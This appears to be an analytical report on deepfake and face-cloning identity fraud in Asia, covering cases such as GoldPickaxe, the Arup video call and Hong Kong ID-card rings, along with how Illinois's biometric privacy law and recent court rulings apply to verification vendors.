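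The police statement is the best evidence that thieves have used the videos. Group-IB's summary of it does not include the number of victims, the name of any bank or the amount stolen. It also does not specify whether the criminals cloned the faces or just replayed the videos.

The loss most often linked to GoldPickaxe may not have involved it. In February 2024, Vietnamese media reported that someone had lost more than $40,000 after following a malicious app's instructions, which included a face scan. Group-IB suspected GoldPickaxe mainly because of the face scan, and had no direct evidence that it had reached Vietnam. Vietnam's central bank was planning to require face checks for transfers from April 2024, so the thieves may not have needed the victim's face, though some banks may have required face checks earlier.

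In July 2026, the mobile security company Zimperium reported in *GoldPickaxe Returns* that it had found 19 samples of a new Android version of the GoldPickaxe malware on devices in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United States. One sample had a list of 118 banking apps and appeared to be aimed at Indonesia. The malware can show a victim a message that her face scan has failed, which gives the thieves a chance to get another recording. Zimperium describes how criminals could use the videos to get past identity checks, but does not document a theft.

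The Bangladeshi alert gives an average loss of $1,700 per successful case and losses of at least $3 million a year in one region, which implies roughly 1,800 thefts a year. But these figures cover all the malware from the group behind GoldPickaxe, and some of it can take over a phone and capture the owner's PIN, so a theft by this group doesn't prove that anyone used the victim's face. The alert's evidence on whether faces were used is the same Thai police statement from 2024.

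The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that a court in Changsha, China, sentenced a university student named Wu to one year and ten months in prison for stealing more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) over four months. According to the court, Wu worked with a group whose members posed as customer service staff from video platforms and game companies and persuaded victims to install remote-control apps. They passed the victims' photos and personal details to Wu, who had the photos turned into moving faces and used them to reset payment passwords.

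This is one of the few cases in which a court has established both where the face came from and how the criminal used it. The photographs came from the victims' own phones. A photograph was enough to pass the face check, but Wu also needed each victim's identity number, phone number and authentication codes.

### Faces bought online

In the best-known Chinese case, two people named Wu and Zhou (the student in Changsha is a different Wu) targeted a government tax platform. They had been operating since 2018, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, then used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They sent the videos to the platform through an injection attack. The platform accepted them, and a shell company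 could then issue fake tax invoices.

Prosecutors in Shanghai valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), the total written on them. The tax lost would be much smaller. TechNadu reports that a portrait with its identity data cost as little as $4.50, so the group's costs were low. The same people also helped others get past face checks in payment, security and shopping apps, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a newspaper report on the prosecutors' press conference.

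The evidence for the method is strong, because a suspect described it and prosecutors brought charges. The photos have been traced only as far as the market, so they could have come from a verification vendor, a school, a hacked phone or a public profile.

Yuan provides one clue about the wider trade. The same prosecutors' office had brought civil claims over personal data stolen from industries including private education, pension insurance, property agencies and bank lending. Data from bank lending did therefore reach criminals, but the listed types include names, birth dates, addresses and identity numbers, not photographs.

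A second clue comes from *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), an article by Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), reporters at the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. It describes a seller offering 20,000 sets of face photos for 0.5 yuan each, or 10,000 yuan for the lot. He sent two samples, which showed people holding up their identity cards. Few people take that kind of photo unless somebody has asked them to prove who they are, so the photos may well have been made for an identity check. That check may not have been genuine, since a fake lender or employer can ask for the same pose. The article does not say where the seller got the photos.

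A large collection of personal data can yield little profit. CCTV's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025) describes a man named Fu who bought more than 1.95 million personal records online. He used face-swapping software to enter the payment accounts of 23 people, changed the passwords and phone numbers on five of the accounts, and bought two mobile phones for 15,996 yuan (about $2,200) with one person's bank card. A court in Nanjing sentenced him to four and a half years in October 2024.

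Fu tried several payment platforms but got into only one. A prosecutor said that this platform let users change their password with only a face check, and that one more step would have stopped him. The platform has since fixed the problem. Finding a company with a weak check evidently mattered more than the number of faces he could animate. CCTV does not say how many of the 1.95 million records included a photograph, or who had collected them.

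The faces in two other cases have also been traced only as far as the seller. A man named Xu bought face images of about 130 people in June 2021 and used them with bypass software to unblock online gaming accounts, earning 6,000 yuan, according to Biometric Update. In March 2026, police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos for registering fake accounts. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) connects the network to illegal trading in personal data. The OECD entry is a short AI-written summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the outline of the case.

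### Lost and stolen identity cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police have described three fraud rings that started from physical identity cards. The first operated from September 2022 to July 2023 with cards stolen from at least eight people. The Standard reported that the ring opened 54 bank accounts and applied for up to 90 loans from 20 lenders, and that four of the applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (about $25,600).

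Lo, in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, reports that the ring used face swapping in at least 20 loan applications, one of which was approved, for HK$70,000. The other applications, up to 70 of them, produced three loans. The success rates were about 5% with a face swap and 4% without, but there were too few loans for the difference to be meaningful. Police initially arrested six people. The Hong Kong government later put the total at nine and called it the first detected case of AI face-swapping in the city.

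Later rings did much better by changing the portrait on the card instead of the live face. An identity check compares these two pictures, and an attacker can fake either one. The ring in South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) had at least 21 cards that their owners had reported lost. Members used AI to blend a scammer's features into the portrait on the card, then submitted the scammer's own selfie. The face in the selfie was real, so a liveness check would have had no fake face to detect.

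Thirty of the ring's 44 applications for bank accounts succeeded. In half of these, the criminals had blended the two faces, and in the rest they had replaced the portrait with a scammer's photo, which required no cloning and no likeness of the victim. Police linked the accounts to HK$860,000 in loans and card purchases and more than HK$1.2 million in laundered money.

The third ring, active between September 2024 and April 2025, also blended its members' faces with the portraits on lost cards. The Standard reports that it applied for 23 accounts and got 19. Police arrested 22 people on suspicion of offenses that included laundering more than HK$190 million ($24.4 million), according to South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The accounts brought in only about HK$220,000 in loans and credit cards, but were worth far more as a way to move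 money stolen from other people.

| Ring | Faked picture | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Live face, in at least 20 loan applications | Up to 90, for loans | 4 (1 with a face swap) |
| Arrests in April 2025 | Portrait on the card | 44, for accounts | 30 (68%) |
| 2024–25, 22 arrests | Portrait on the card | 23, for accounts | 19 (83%) |

Granting a loan is riskier for a bank than opening an account, so part of the difference is unrelated to faces. Even so, the two later rings needed a genuine card, or possibly a good image of one, but no selfie or liveness video of the cardholder. Leaked document scans might therefore be almost as useful for this kind of fraud as lost cards, while leaked face videos would add little.

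The police accounts are fairly good evidence about the source because officers could compare the card numbers with reports of lost and stolen cards. In the first case, they also seized a missing card and 13 forged ones. In April 2025, police were still investigating how the second ring had obtained its cards.

### More than 1,100 attempts on an Indonesian lender

In August 2024 an Indonesian financial institution asked Group-IB to investigate deepfake fraud in its app. Group-IB identified more than 1,100 attempts to use AI-altered photos to pass the identity check for loan applications. The attackers took the portrait from a victim's identity document, changed details such as clothing and hairstyle, and submitted the result as a new photo of the victim. This method resembles the account-opening attack that Amada and colleagues describe.

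Group-IB says the attackers obtained the documents through channels "such as malware, social media, and the dark web", but this is a general list of common sources. The company does not say which channel each victim's documents came from, or whether any had previously been in a lender's files. It mentions GoldPickaxe as an example of malware that collects such material, but does not connect GoldPickaxe to these applications.

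The widely repeated loss figure of $138.5 million is an extrapolation that does not match the numbers behind it. Group-IB applied the fraud rate at this lender, 0.05% of two million users, to 166.2 million Indonesians of working age, which gives 83,100 frauds. At $5,000 each, they would cost $415.5 million, exactly three times the published figure. Group-IB calls the published figure the loss over three months, so it may be a mislabeled monthly average.

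Both numbers are calculated on the assumption that every Indonesian of working age has an account with a similar lender and that every attempt produces a loan. If all 1,100 attempts on this lender had succeeded, it would have lost about $5.5 million. Group-IB does not say how much the lender lost.

Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts to get past one lender's liveness checks with injected AI-generated images between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. Group-IB also found biometric datasets and cloned voices on sale for as little as $5.

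### The Arup video call

The largest loss in these cases involved no identity check. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the British engineering and design firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first, but after the call he sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

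Everyone else on the call was fake. A senior police officer said the scammers had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube and used deepfakes to imitate their voices (quoted in Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Police later added that the scammers had recorded the meeting in advance. China Daily (2024) reported that there was no real interaction, which means the scammers did not need a clone that could answer questions. It also reported that they ended the call after giving instructions and sent the rest by instant message.

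Of these cases, Arup has the clearest evidence of where a voice came from, but it calls for some caution. Police named YouTube as the source within about a week of receiving the report, when they had made no arrests. They may have recognized the footage or just assumed it came from the most obvious place. Their later account still referred to publicly available clips.

Four months later, an employee of another multinational lost HK$4 million after a meeting with a fake chief financial officer, according to China Daily.

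Identity checks may have played a part in how the Arup fraudsters received the money. The Hong Kong government said it went to five local bank accounts. Somebody had to open or acquire those accounts, and police have not said how they did it.

### What sellers on Telegram offered

People who launder stolen money need a steady supply of mule accounts, and a market now helps them get past face checks. In April 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation of 22 public Telegram channels and groups in Chinese, Vietnamese and English. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* reports that these channels and groups offered stolen biometric data and software for replacing a phone's camera signal. Sellers promised access to companies including the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the Spanish bank BBVA and the British financial app Revolut.

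All three companies said they were aware of such bypasses, and Telegram said it had removed the channels. These statements don't show how often the services work, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. A bank may not notice a successful bypass until much later, if at all.

The investigation opens with a demonstration in which the image shown to a banking app did not resemble the account holder. If the demonstration was genuine, the attacker got in without a good likeness, perhaps by tampering with the app so that its face check no longer worked. A criminal who can do that may not need leaked selfies or any other recording of the victim.

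Recordings still have some value to this market. Sergiy Yakymchuk, chief executive of the security company Talsec, told the magazine that attackers increasingly tamper with both the phone and the bank's app, and then supply "a mix of stolen biometrics and deepfakes". This suggests that an altered app is not always enough. Many checks also run partly on the vendor's servers, where altering the app does not affect the comparison.

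The channels are good evidence that people sell stolen faces, but they are much less reliable on where the faces came from. "Stolen biometrics" is the sellers' description of their product, and a buyer who wants mule accounts has little reason to ask about the source as long as the face matches the document. The Nexus site, which sold stolen driver's licenses, was unusual because a journalist managed to trace where its stock came from.

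Stricter identity checks stop some criminals but probably increase demand for facial data, because they give other criminals a reason to buy it. Vietnam, for example, has required biometric checks since 2024 for bank transfers above 10 million dong ($380), and it recently added face scans for mobile phone subscriptions.

### People who sell their own faces

A criminal can also pay people for recordings of themselves. iProov, which sells liveness checks, and the news site 404 Media have both reported on people who sell their identity documents and face videos. This may be the best material for an attacker, because the face matches the document, the video is recent, and he can ask for any movements he wants. There is also no breach for a company to report.

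Deleting old recordings would not affect the supply of paid participants. These participants are not impersonation victims in the usual sense, although they may not understand that accounts in their names will be used for fraud. The price they accept limits what a stolen file is worth, because a buyer can pay a participant instead. A leaked archive is more useful mainly when the buyer needs thousands of people at once, or one particular person.

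Some criminals rent a whole account instead of using a recording. Fifteen of the 22 people arrested in the third Hong Kong case were "stooge account holders". The South China Morning Post reports that in another case from April 2025, a ring brought people from mainland China to Hong Kong to open accounts with false employment and address documents. These people showed the bank their own faces. The police connected the ring to 61 scams with losses of HK$26.7 million.

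### Invented faces, and how vendors count them

An attacker who does not need to impersonate a specific person can use software to generate both a fictitious face and an identity document. Group-IB cites a 404 Media report about a service that charged as little as $15 for a synthetic ID and whose documents had reportedly passed a major cryptocurrency exchange's checks. This works best where companies rely on the picture alone, because an invented person's document should fail a check against an official register.

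Shufti, a verification vendor, found that fully synthetic faces were the largest category of deepfake fraud in 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports the other categories.

| Category | Share of deepfake fraud in 2025 | Does it need a real person's image? |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic faces | 42.3% | No |
| Live video deepfakes | 28.1% | Sometimes, since the face may be real or invented |
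| Face swaps | 17.6% | Yes, of the victim |
| Document deepfakes | 11.9% | Sometimes, for the portrait |

On these figures, at most about 58% of the deepfake fraud could have used a real victim's picture, and only the face swaps (17.6%) clearly did. Archives could have supplied some of those pictures, but so could lost cards, social media and other sources.

The vendors' percentages are less reliable than they look. A vendor counts the sessions that its own software or staff identified as fake, sorts them into categories it has defined, and divides by the total. The count leaves out fakes that went undetected. If invented faces are easier to spot than a good face swap of a real person, they will be overrepresented.

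The categories also overlap. According to ASIS International, the most effective attacks combine techniques, for example by injecting a synthetic face as live video. Two vendors might put the same attack in different categories.

A high count of attempts can also come from a few persistent people. Group-IB traced its 1,100 attempts in Indonesia to 45 devices, or about 24 attempts per device. Many of those "devices" were probably copies of the app running on the same phone, so there may have been fewer than 45 criminals. One small group that prefers invented faces can shift a vendor's annual percentages.

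The definition of a deepfake also excludes unaltered liveness videos of real customers and videos that people recorded for payment, which are the material most relevant to archives. In Persona's count, which covered fraudulent selfies in general, injected videos of real people were more common than injected AI-made selfies. The two vendors have different customers and counted different things, so both may be right.

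Some industry figures come from surveys rather than counts of attacks. Signicat, another identity company, claims that 42.5% of detected fraud attempts in the financial sector are due to AI. According to BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent*, the data comes from a survey of 1,200 people working in finance and payments in seven European countries. Signicat's 42.5% and Shufti's 42.3% don't confirm each other, because Signicat's figure is based on a survey about all fraud and Shufti's is a vendor's breakdown of deepfakes.

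### Why no case leads back to an archive

The table shows how far investigators have traced the faces and voices in the main cases.

| Case | Immediate source | Earlier source | Reported loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldPickaxe, Thailand | Victims' phones | None needed | No total published | Malware analysis and police statement |
| Changsha student | Victims' phones | None needed | Over 50,000 yuan | Conviction |
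| Tax invoices, Shanghai | Online black market | Unknown | Invoices for 500 million yuan | Prosecution |
| Fu, Nanjing | Online purchase | Unknown | 15,996 yuan | Conviction |
| Hong Kong loans, 2022–23 | Stolen identity cards | Card owners | HK$200,000 | Police statement |
| Hong Kong accounts, 2024–25 (two rings) | Lost identity cards | Card owners; route unclear | HK$1.08 million in loans and card spending, plus laundering | Police statements |
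| Indonesian lender | Malware, social media or dark web | Unknown | Not published | Security company's investigation |
| Arup | YouTube | Public footage | HK$200 million | Police statement |

None of these cases establishes that a bank or vendor was the source. Archives may still have supplied impersonators, since the sources on such a list will mostly be the ones investigators can identify easily. Police who find a lost identity card in a suspect's apartment know where the portrait came from, but if they find a folder of 10,000 selfies, they know only that the suspect had them.

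Courts also have little need to trace the records to their source. In the Nanjing case, buying the records was itself a crime, so prosecutors could convict Fu without finding out who had first collected them. The seller may not know either, if he bought the files from someone else. Copying, cropping and compression can remove file names and dates that would help identify the source.

The victim usually cannot help trace the source, because she may have shown the same license to a bank, a car rental company and three apps, and used the same photo on a social network. A bank that discovers the fraud sees the fake face but not the file used to make it. If the bank suspected its own vendor, it would have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet until it was sure.

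Any fraud that used data from the largest known breach has also had little time to reach court, since the Nexus site became public in September 2026. In Hong Kong, the cards that one ring used went missing in 2023 and 2024, and police made arrests in April 2025. The Shanghai defendants had been operating since 2018, and prosecutors announced the case in January 2021. A fraud that used licenses from Nexus might not lead to a conviction until 2028.

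The absence of a traced case proves little if tracing is unlikely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of the world's published fraud cases used recordings from an archive, and that investigators had a 2% chance of establishing this in each one. The chance that they would have traced none of the 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If no fraud had ever used an archive, the chance of seeing no traced case would be 100%. That is only one and a half times as high, so the absence is weak evidence that archives were not the source. With a 30% chance of tracing each case, the 67% would fall below 0.1%, and the absence would be strong evidence.

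For the same reason, critics cannot treat the unknown sources as evidence for their view. A black-market photograph with no history fits a hacked phone as well as a hacked vendor. The cases with known sources show that criminals have committed fraud without archives, including the most expensive fraud on the list.

A vendor could in principle improve tracing by comparing an image found on a suspect's computer with its own stored copy, if it still had one. An exact match would help show where the image came from. Krebs traced the Nexus licenses to the company that lost them, but did not connect any particular fraud to the site. To do that, investigators would need to find one of those files in the possession of someone who had used it, and then rule out that he got the same license somewhere else.

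## What biometric privacy law covers, and what the lawsuits have changed

A victim of face cloning usually can't show where the impostor got her picture, so she would struggle to win ordinary damages from a company that had lost it. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) largely avoids that problem by letting people sue over how a company handled their biometric data even if nobody has misused it. Verification vendors have paid millions of dollars to settle such suits.

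The suits have probably done more to improve consent forms than security. BIPA covers templates and excludes photographs, so deleting selfies does not reduce a company's liability under it. In 2026 two federal appeals courts exempted companies that check callers' identities for financial firms, and the courts' reasoning seems to cover face checks too.

### What BIPA requires

BIPA applies to private companies that collect or hold "biometric identifiers", such as voiceprints and scans of face geometry, or information based on them. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), such a company must:

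- publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data, and follow it;
- tell the person in writing, before collecting the data, what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain her written release (since 2024, an electronic signature is enough);
- never sell the data or otherwise profit from it, even with her consent;
- disclose the data only with her consent, to complete a financial transaction she requested, or where another law, a warrant or a subpoena requires it;
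- store the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as securely as other sensitive information, such as driver's license numbers.

Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that the person suing does not need to have suffered any harm beyond the violation itself, so a missing consent form can be enough.

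The main cases against verification vendors have been about consent, although the storage duty seems the most relevant to theft. The storage duty depends partly on industry practice, so a vendor that keeps everything for years might meet the standard if most other vendors do the same. A storage claim is also harder to prove, because the customer would need to know how the vendor protected its servers. For a consent claim, she mainly has to show what did and didn't appear on her screen.

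### Photographs, video and sound

BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier expressly excludes photographs. If a thief stole a customer's selfie, license image and face template from a vendor covered by the law, her claim for careless storage would concern the template, which is the hardest of the three to use for impersonation. If the vendor had deleted its templates before the theft, she might have no storage claim under BIPA, even though the thief could still clone her face from the selfie and license image.

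Excluding photographs made more sense in 2008, when few criminals could have animated one. In its findings, the legislature cited finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and noted that people can change a compromised Social Security number but not a compromised biometric. That concern now applies about equally to a clear photograph of a face.

Vendors have argued that BIPA's exclusion of photographs also covers templates computed from them. The statute gives them some basis, since its definition of "biometric information" leaves out anything derived from an excluded item. Onfido, which Entrust has since bought, made the argument after a user of the online marketplace OfferUp sued over a check of his license and selfie. A federal judge in Chicago rejected it in 2022, because a scan of face geometry is itself an identifier even if the software takes it from a picture.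 A vendor therefore needs consent to compute the template, but BIPA doesn't restrict how long it keeps the picture.

The list of exclusions does not mention video or sound. A court might treat a liveness video as a series of photographs, which would put it outside the law. BIPA is more likely to cover sound recordings because of *Delgado v. Meta*, a proposed class action by an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger. She alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she made audio calls or dictated messages, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*.

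Meta argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify the plaintiff. In a May 2026 decision, Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case before trial. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes her reasoning that it doesn't matter whether Meta identified the user, because "BIPA applies if it could." The plaintiff had presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires a formal enrollment, in which users submit voice samples under their names.

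On that reading, BIPA might cover the call archive of any company that files recordings under customers' names and has voice-matching software. This would be the closest the law has come to protecting the recordings a voice cloner wants. However, Illston declined to define when a recording becomes a voiceprint and found only a factual dispute for trial. The argument would also be hard to extend to selfies, since the statute expressly excludes photographs.

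In September 2026 a judge dismissed a separate voiceprint suit against Meta under California law after finding that the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). The BIPA case continued. A company can't necessarily avoid BIPA by choosing California law in its terms. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois rejected Meta's attempt to do so in a case about face filters, according to the legal news service MLex.

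BIPA also doesn't cover templates that stay on the customer's phone. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (August 2026) described a decision about Samsung's photo app, which computed face templates and stored them on users' phones. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that Samsung did not possess or collect the templates merely by supplying the software.

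### Why customers sued the vendors

BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so a customer can't sue her bank under it. Plaintiffs' lawyers instead sued the vendors that scan faces and voices for financial firms, according to the law firm Katten's *BIPA What Recent Court Decisions Mean for the Financial Industry*. Some of the vendors' other clients, such as online marketplaces, were never exempt.

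| Vendor and client | What the customer alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jumio, first class action | Face templates without proper consent | Settled for $7 million in 2020 |
| Veriff | Face templates without proper consent | Settled for $4 million |
| Onfido, for OfferUp | A template from his license and selfie, without consent | Judge refused to dismiss the case, 2022 |
| Mitek, for HyreCar | A template from his license and selfie, without consent | Appeals court refused to send the case to arbitration, 2022 |
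| Jumio, for Binance (*Davis*) | A template from his license and selfie, without notice or consent | Judge refused to dismiss the case, February 2023 |
| Jumio and BAM Trading (*Kuklinski*) | Face geometry, without proper notice | Judge refused to dismiss the case, April 2023 |
| Pindrop and Amazon, for John Hancock | Voiceprints from phone calls, without consent | Both companies won, May 2026 |
| Nuance, for Charles Schwab | A voiceprint, without written consent | Nuance won, August 2026 |

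None of these outcomes followed a trial. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a settlement costs less than years of litigation, so the two payments are weak evidence that Jumio or Veriff broke the law.

The Mitek case concerned whether a vendor could rely on its client's arbitration terms. HyreCar rents cars to people who drive for ride-hailing services, and its terms required drivers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Mitek, which checked a driver's license and selfie for HyreCar, wanted to use that requirement too, but the Seventh Circuit refused because Mitek was not a party to the agreement. A vendor that works unseen inside a client's app may therefore not be protected by the client's terms, which gives it a reason to show customers its own terms and consent form.

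*Davis v. Jumio Corporation* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, summarizes a complaint by a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He signed up in January 2021 and uploaded his driver's license and a photograph of his face. He alleged that Jumio computed templates from both pictures and compared them without giving notice or getting consent. He also alleged that customers would probably not know Jumio was involved, because its software ran inside Binance's app.

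Jumio argued that Binance, not Jumio itself, was a financial institution, and that imposing BIPA on Jumio would in effect impose it on Binance. Judge Andrea Wood was not persuaded at that stage. Binance had called itself a financial institution in other lawsuits, but she did not have to accept that description, and "cryptocurrency marketplace" has no settled meaning comparable to "bank". She also doubted that making Jumio get consent would amount to regulating Binance, but left that question for later in the case.

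*Kuklinski* involved BAM Trading, the company that runs Binance's American exchange. According to law professor Goldman's *Do Mandatory Age Verification Laws Conflict with Biometric Privacy Laws?*, the customer photographed his license, then fitted his face into an oval until the app displayed "Scanning completed" and "Analyzing biometric data". But he alleged that neither company's legal documents contained the disclosures BIPA requires, such as why the data is collected and how long it is stored.

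Duane Morris' *Privacy Class Action Review* (2024) reports that the judge thought it "doubtful" that the exemption covered either company. Jumio had also claimed a free-speech right to make recordings, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy suit nets Jumio and crypto firm Binance*, but that did not get the case dismissed either. So in early 2023, a vendor could not count on being covered by its client's exemption.

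### How vendors became financial institutions

The appeals courts changed this in 2026. In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, Illinois residents had phoned John Hancock, a financial company that used Amazon's call-center service and Pindrop's voice recognition to authenticate callers. On May 12, the Third Circuit appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Pindrop was itself a financial institution (ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026)).

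The Seventh Circuit agreed on August 28 in a suit against Nuance, which supplied voice identification to the brokerage Charles Schwab. Judge Frank Easterbrook set out the reasoning in the opinion, available as Law.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). It has four steps:

1. BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.
2. That act covers any institution whose business is a financial activity under federal banking law.
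3. Financial activities include anything the Federal Reserve has found to be closely related to banking.
4. A Federal Reserve regulation includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions".

A company that authenticates a bank's customers is therefore a financial institution, even if it never handles money. This argument follows the definitions closely, but the result is odd because the Federal Reserve's list determines which businesses a financial holding company may enter and was not written to decide who is responsible for a customer's voiceprint. A federal judge had already extended the exemption beyond finance to Northwestern University because it lends money to students, as Lopez and Hasan (2026) recount in *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act*.

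Both cases involved voices, but the four steps don't depend on the kind of biometric. A vendor that checks a selfie when someone opens a bank account could make the same argument. In a case like *Davis*, Jumio could now also claim that it is itself a financial institution, whether or not Binance is one.

Easterbrook limited the exemption, writing that Nuance was exempt "to the extent that" it authenticated Schwab's customers in financial transactions. The same vendor might therefore be exempt when it checks a borrower but liable when it checks a dating site user. Vendors will probably point out that the regulation also mentions nonfinancial transactions, but the court did not need to decide whether the exemption covers those. Illinois state courts are also free to read their own law more narrowly than federal courts do.

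Companies can also defend themselves by showing that the relevant conduct happened mainly outside Illinois. The Third Circuit ruled for Amazon on this ground because Amazon processed the calls in Virginia, Pindrop authenticated callers from Georgia, and John Hancock operated from Massachusetts. Many vendors run their checks on distant servers, so this defense could protect them even when the client is not a financial firm.

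The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act has its own privacy and security rules, which can protect a customer's photographs as well as her biometric template. A vendor that claims BIPA's exemption for financial institutions would find it hard to deny that these federal rules apply to it. But customers can't sue under the act, so enforcement depends on regulators.

Easterbrook also wrote in *Cisneros* that, as far as the court could see, Nuance's data could verify a caller but could not be used to imitate her voice. He called such one-way systems "inherently secure", which is too strong as a general rule, because template inversion has succeeded on faces. The remark did not decide the case, and it concerned the voiceprint, not any recordings of Schwab's calls.

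### From damages per scan to damages per person

For a time, the amount a company could owe depended on how often it had scanned each person. In *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023), a case about workers' fingerprints, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan without proper consent created a new claim. The hamburger chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure*.

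The legislature amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. For example, if a bank's vendor covered by BIPA scanned the faces of 100,000 customers ten times each by the same method without proper consent, each customer could recover once, not once per scan.

| Company's fault | Ten scans counted separately | One recovery per person |
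|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | 100,000 × 10 × $1,000 = $1 billion | 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million |
| Reckless or intentional ($5,000) | 100,000 × 10 × $5,000 = $5 billion | 100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million |

The amendment cuts the maximum by 90% in this example, and by more for a company that scans faces at every login. It has no effect on a vendor that scans each customer once. A vendor that unlawfully collected both a face template and a voiceprint might still owe each customer damages twice, because they are different identifiers. The amendment limits damages for repeated disclosures only when they go to the same recipient, so a vendor that passes templates to several companies could owe more.

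On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* that the new limit applied to lawsuits already under way, which had been unclear. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not what the law prohibits, and that Illinois applies such changes to pending cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups had filed a brief urging this result.

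One plaintiff's case could have involved one violation or 1,500, depending on how violations were counted, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. At $5,000 each, 1,500 violations would come to $7.5 million. The count also affects which court can hear a case. Mondaq's *BIPA Alert Seventh Circuit Ruling Applies BIPA Amendments Retroactively* notes that an individual claim may now fall below the $75,000 minimum for many federal suits. A class action needs more than $5 million at stake, which means over 1,000 people at $5,000 each. A large vendor would easily have that many customers.

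Several state courts had ruled the other way on retroactivity, and the Seventh Circuit's view does not bind them. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have a reason to prefer state court. Lawyers still expected *Clay* to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

The table shows maximum amounts, not predictions. Under BIPA, a winning plaintiff "may" recover the fixed sums, and courts have treated them as discretionary. Lopez and Hasan count more than $800 million in BIPA settlements from Meta, Google and TikTok alone, far more than Jumio and Veriff paid. None of those three is a verification vendor, so most of the settlement money BIPA is known for has little to do with identity checks.

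### New suits over breaches and voices

The theft from IDScan.net led to at least four class actions within about a week of the first news report. All four are in federal court in Louisiana, where the company has its headquarters (Muncaster, 2026, *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*). The plaintiffs want damages and better internal security. Unlike the consent cases, these suits and those against Mercor follow a known theft.

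BIPA would be an awkward basis for such claims, because a license scan is a photograph and IDScan.net would probably argue that it stored the scans outside Illinois. An Illinois driver would have a better case if the company had also computed a face template from her portrait. One law firm looking for clients advises people to ask the business whether it also kept a selfie or infrared images, so even the plaintiffs' lawyers may not know exactly what the thieves could have taken.

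In response to the breach, John Strand, who owns a security company, suggested that large collections of personal data should have protections similar to those for health records. Such protections could cover the pictures themselves, which BIPA does not. They would not necessarily shorten how long companies keep the data, though, because hospitals keep records for years.

A group of customers also sued Walmart in August 2026, accusing it of illegally collecting their voiceprints (Robert (2026), in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). Walmart is mainly a store, so it may be less able than Schwab to claim the financial exemption. If a bank and a store used the same voice software, BIPA could protect the store's customers better, although a thief would usually prefer the bank's recordings.

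### Texas, the Federal Trade Commission and Europe

Other authorities enforce biometric or privacy rules without relying mainly on private class actions.

| Law or authority | Who can act | Does it cover stored photographs? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA, Illinois | Anyone aggrieved | No | $1,000 or $5,000, usually once per person |
| Texas biometric law | State attorney general | No | Up to $25,000 per violation |
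| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agency | Yes, if the company acted unfairly or deceptively | Orders to change practices and delete data |
| GDPR, European Union | Regulators, and people who can show damage | Yes | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

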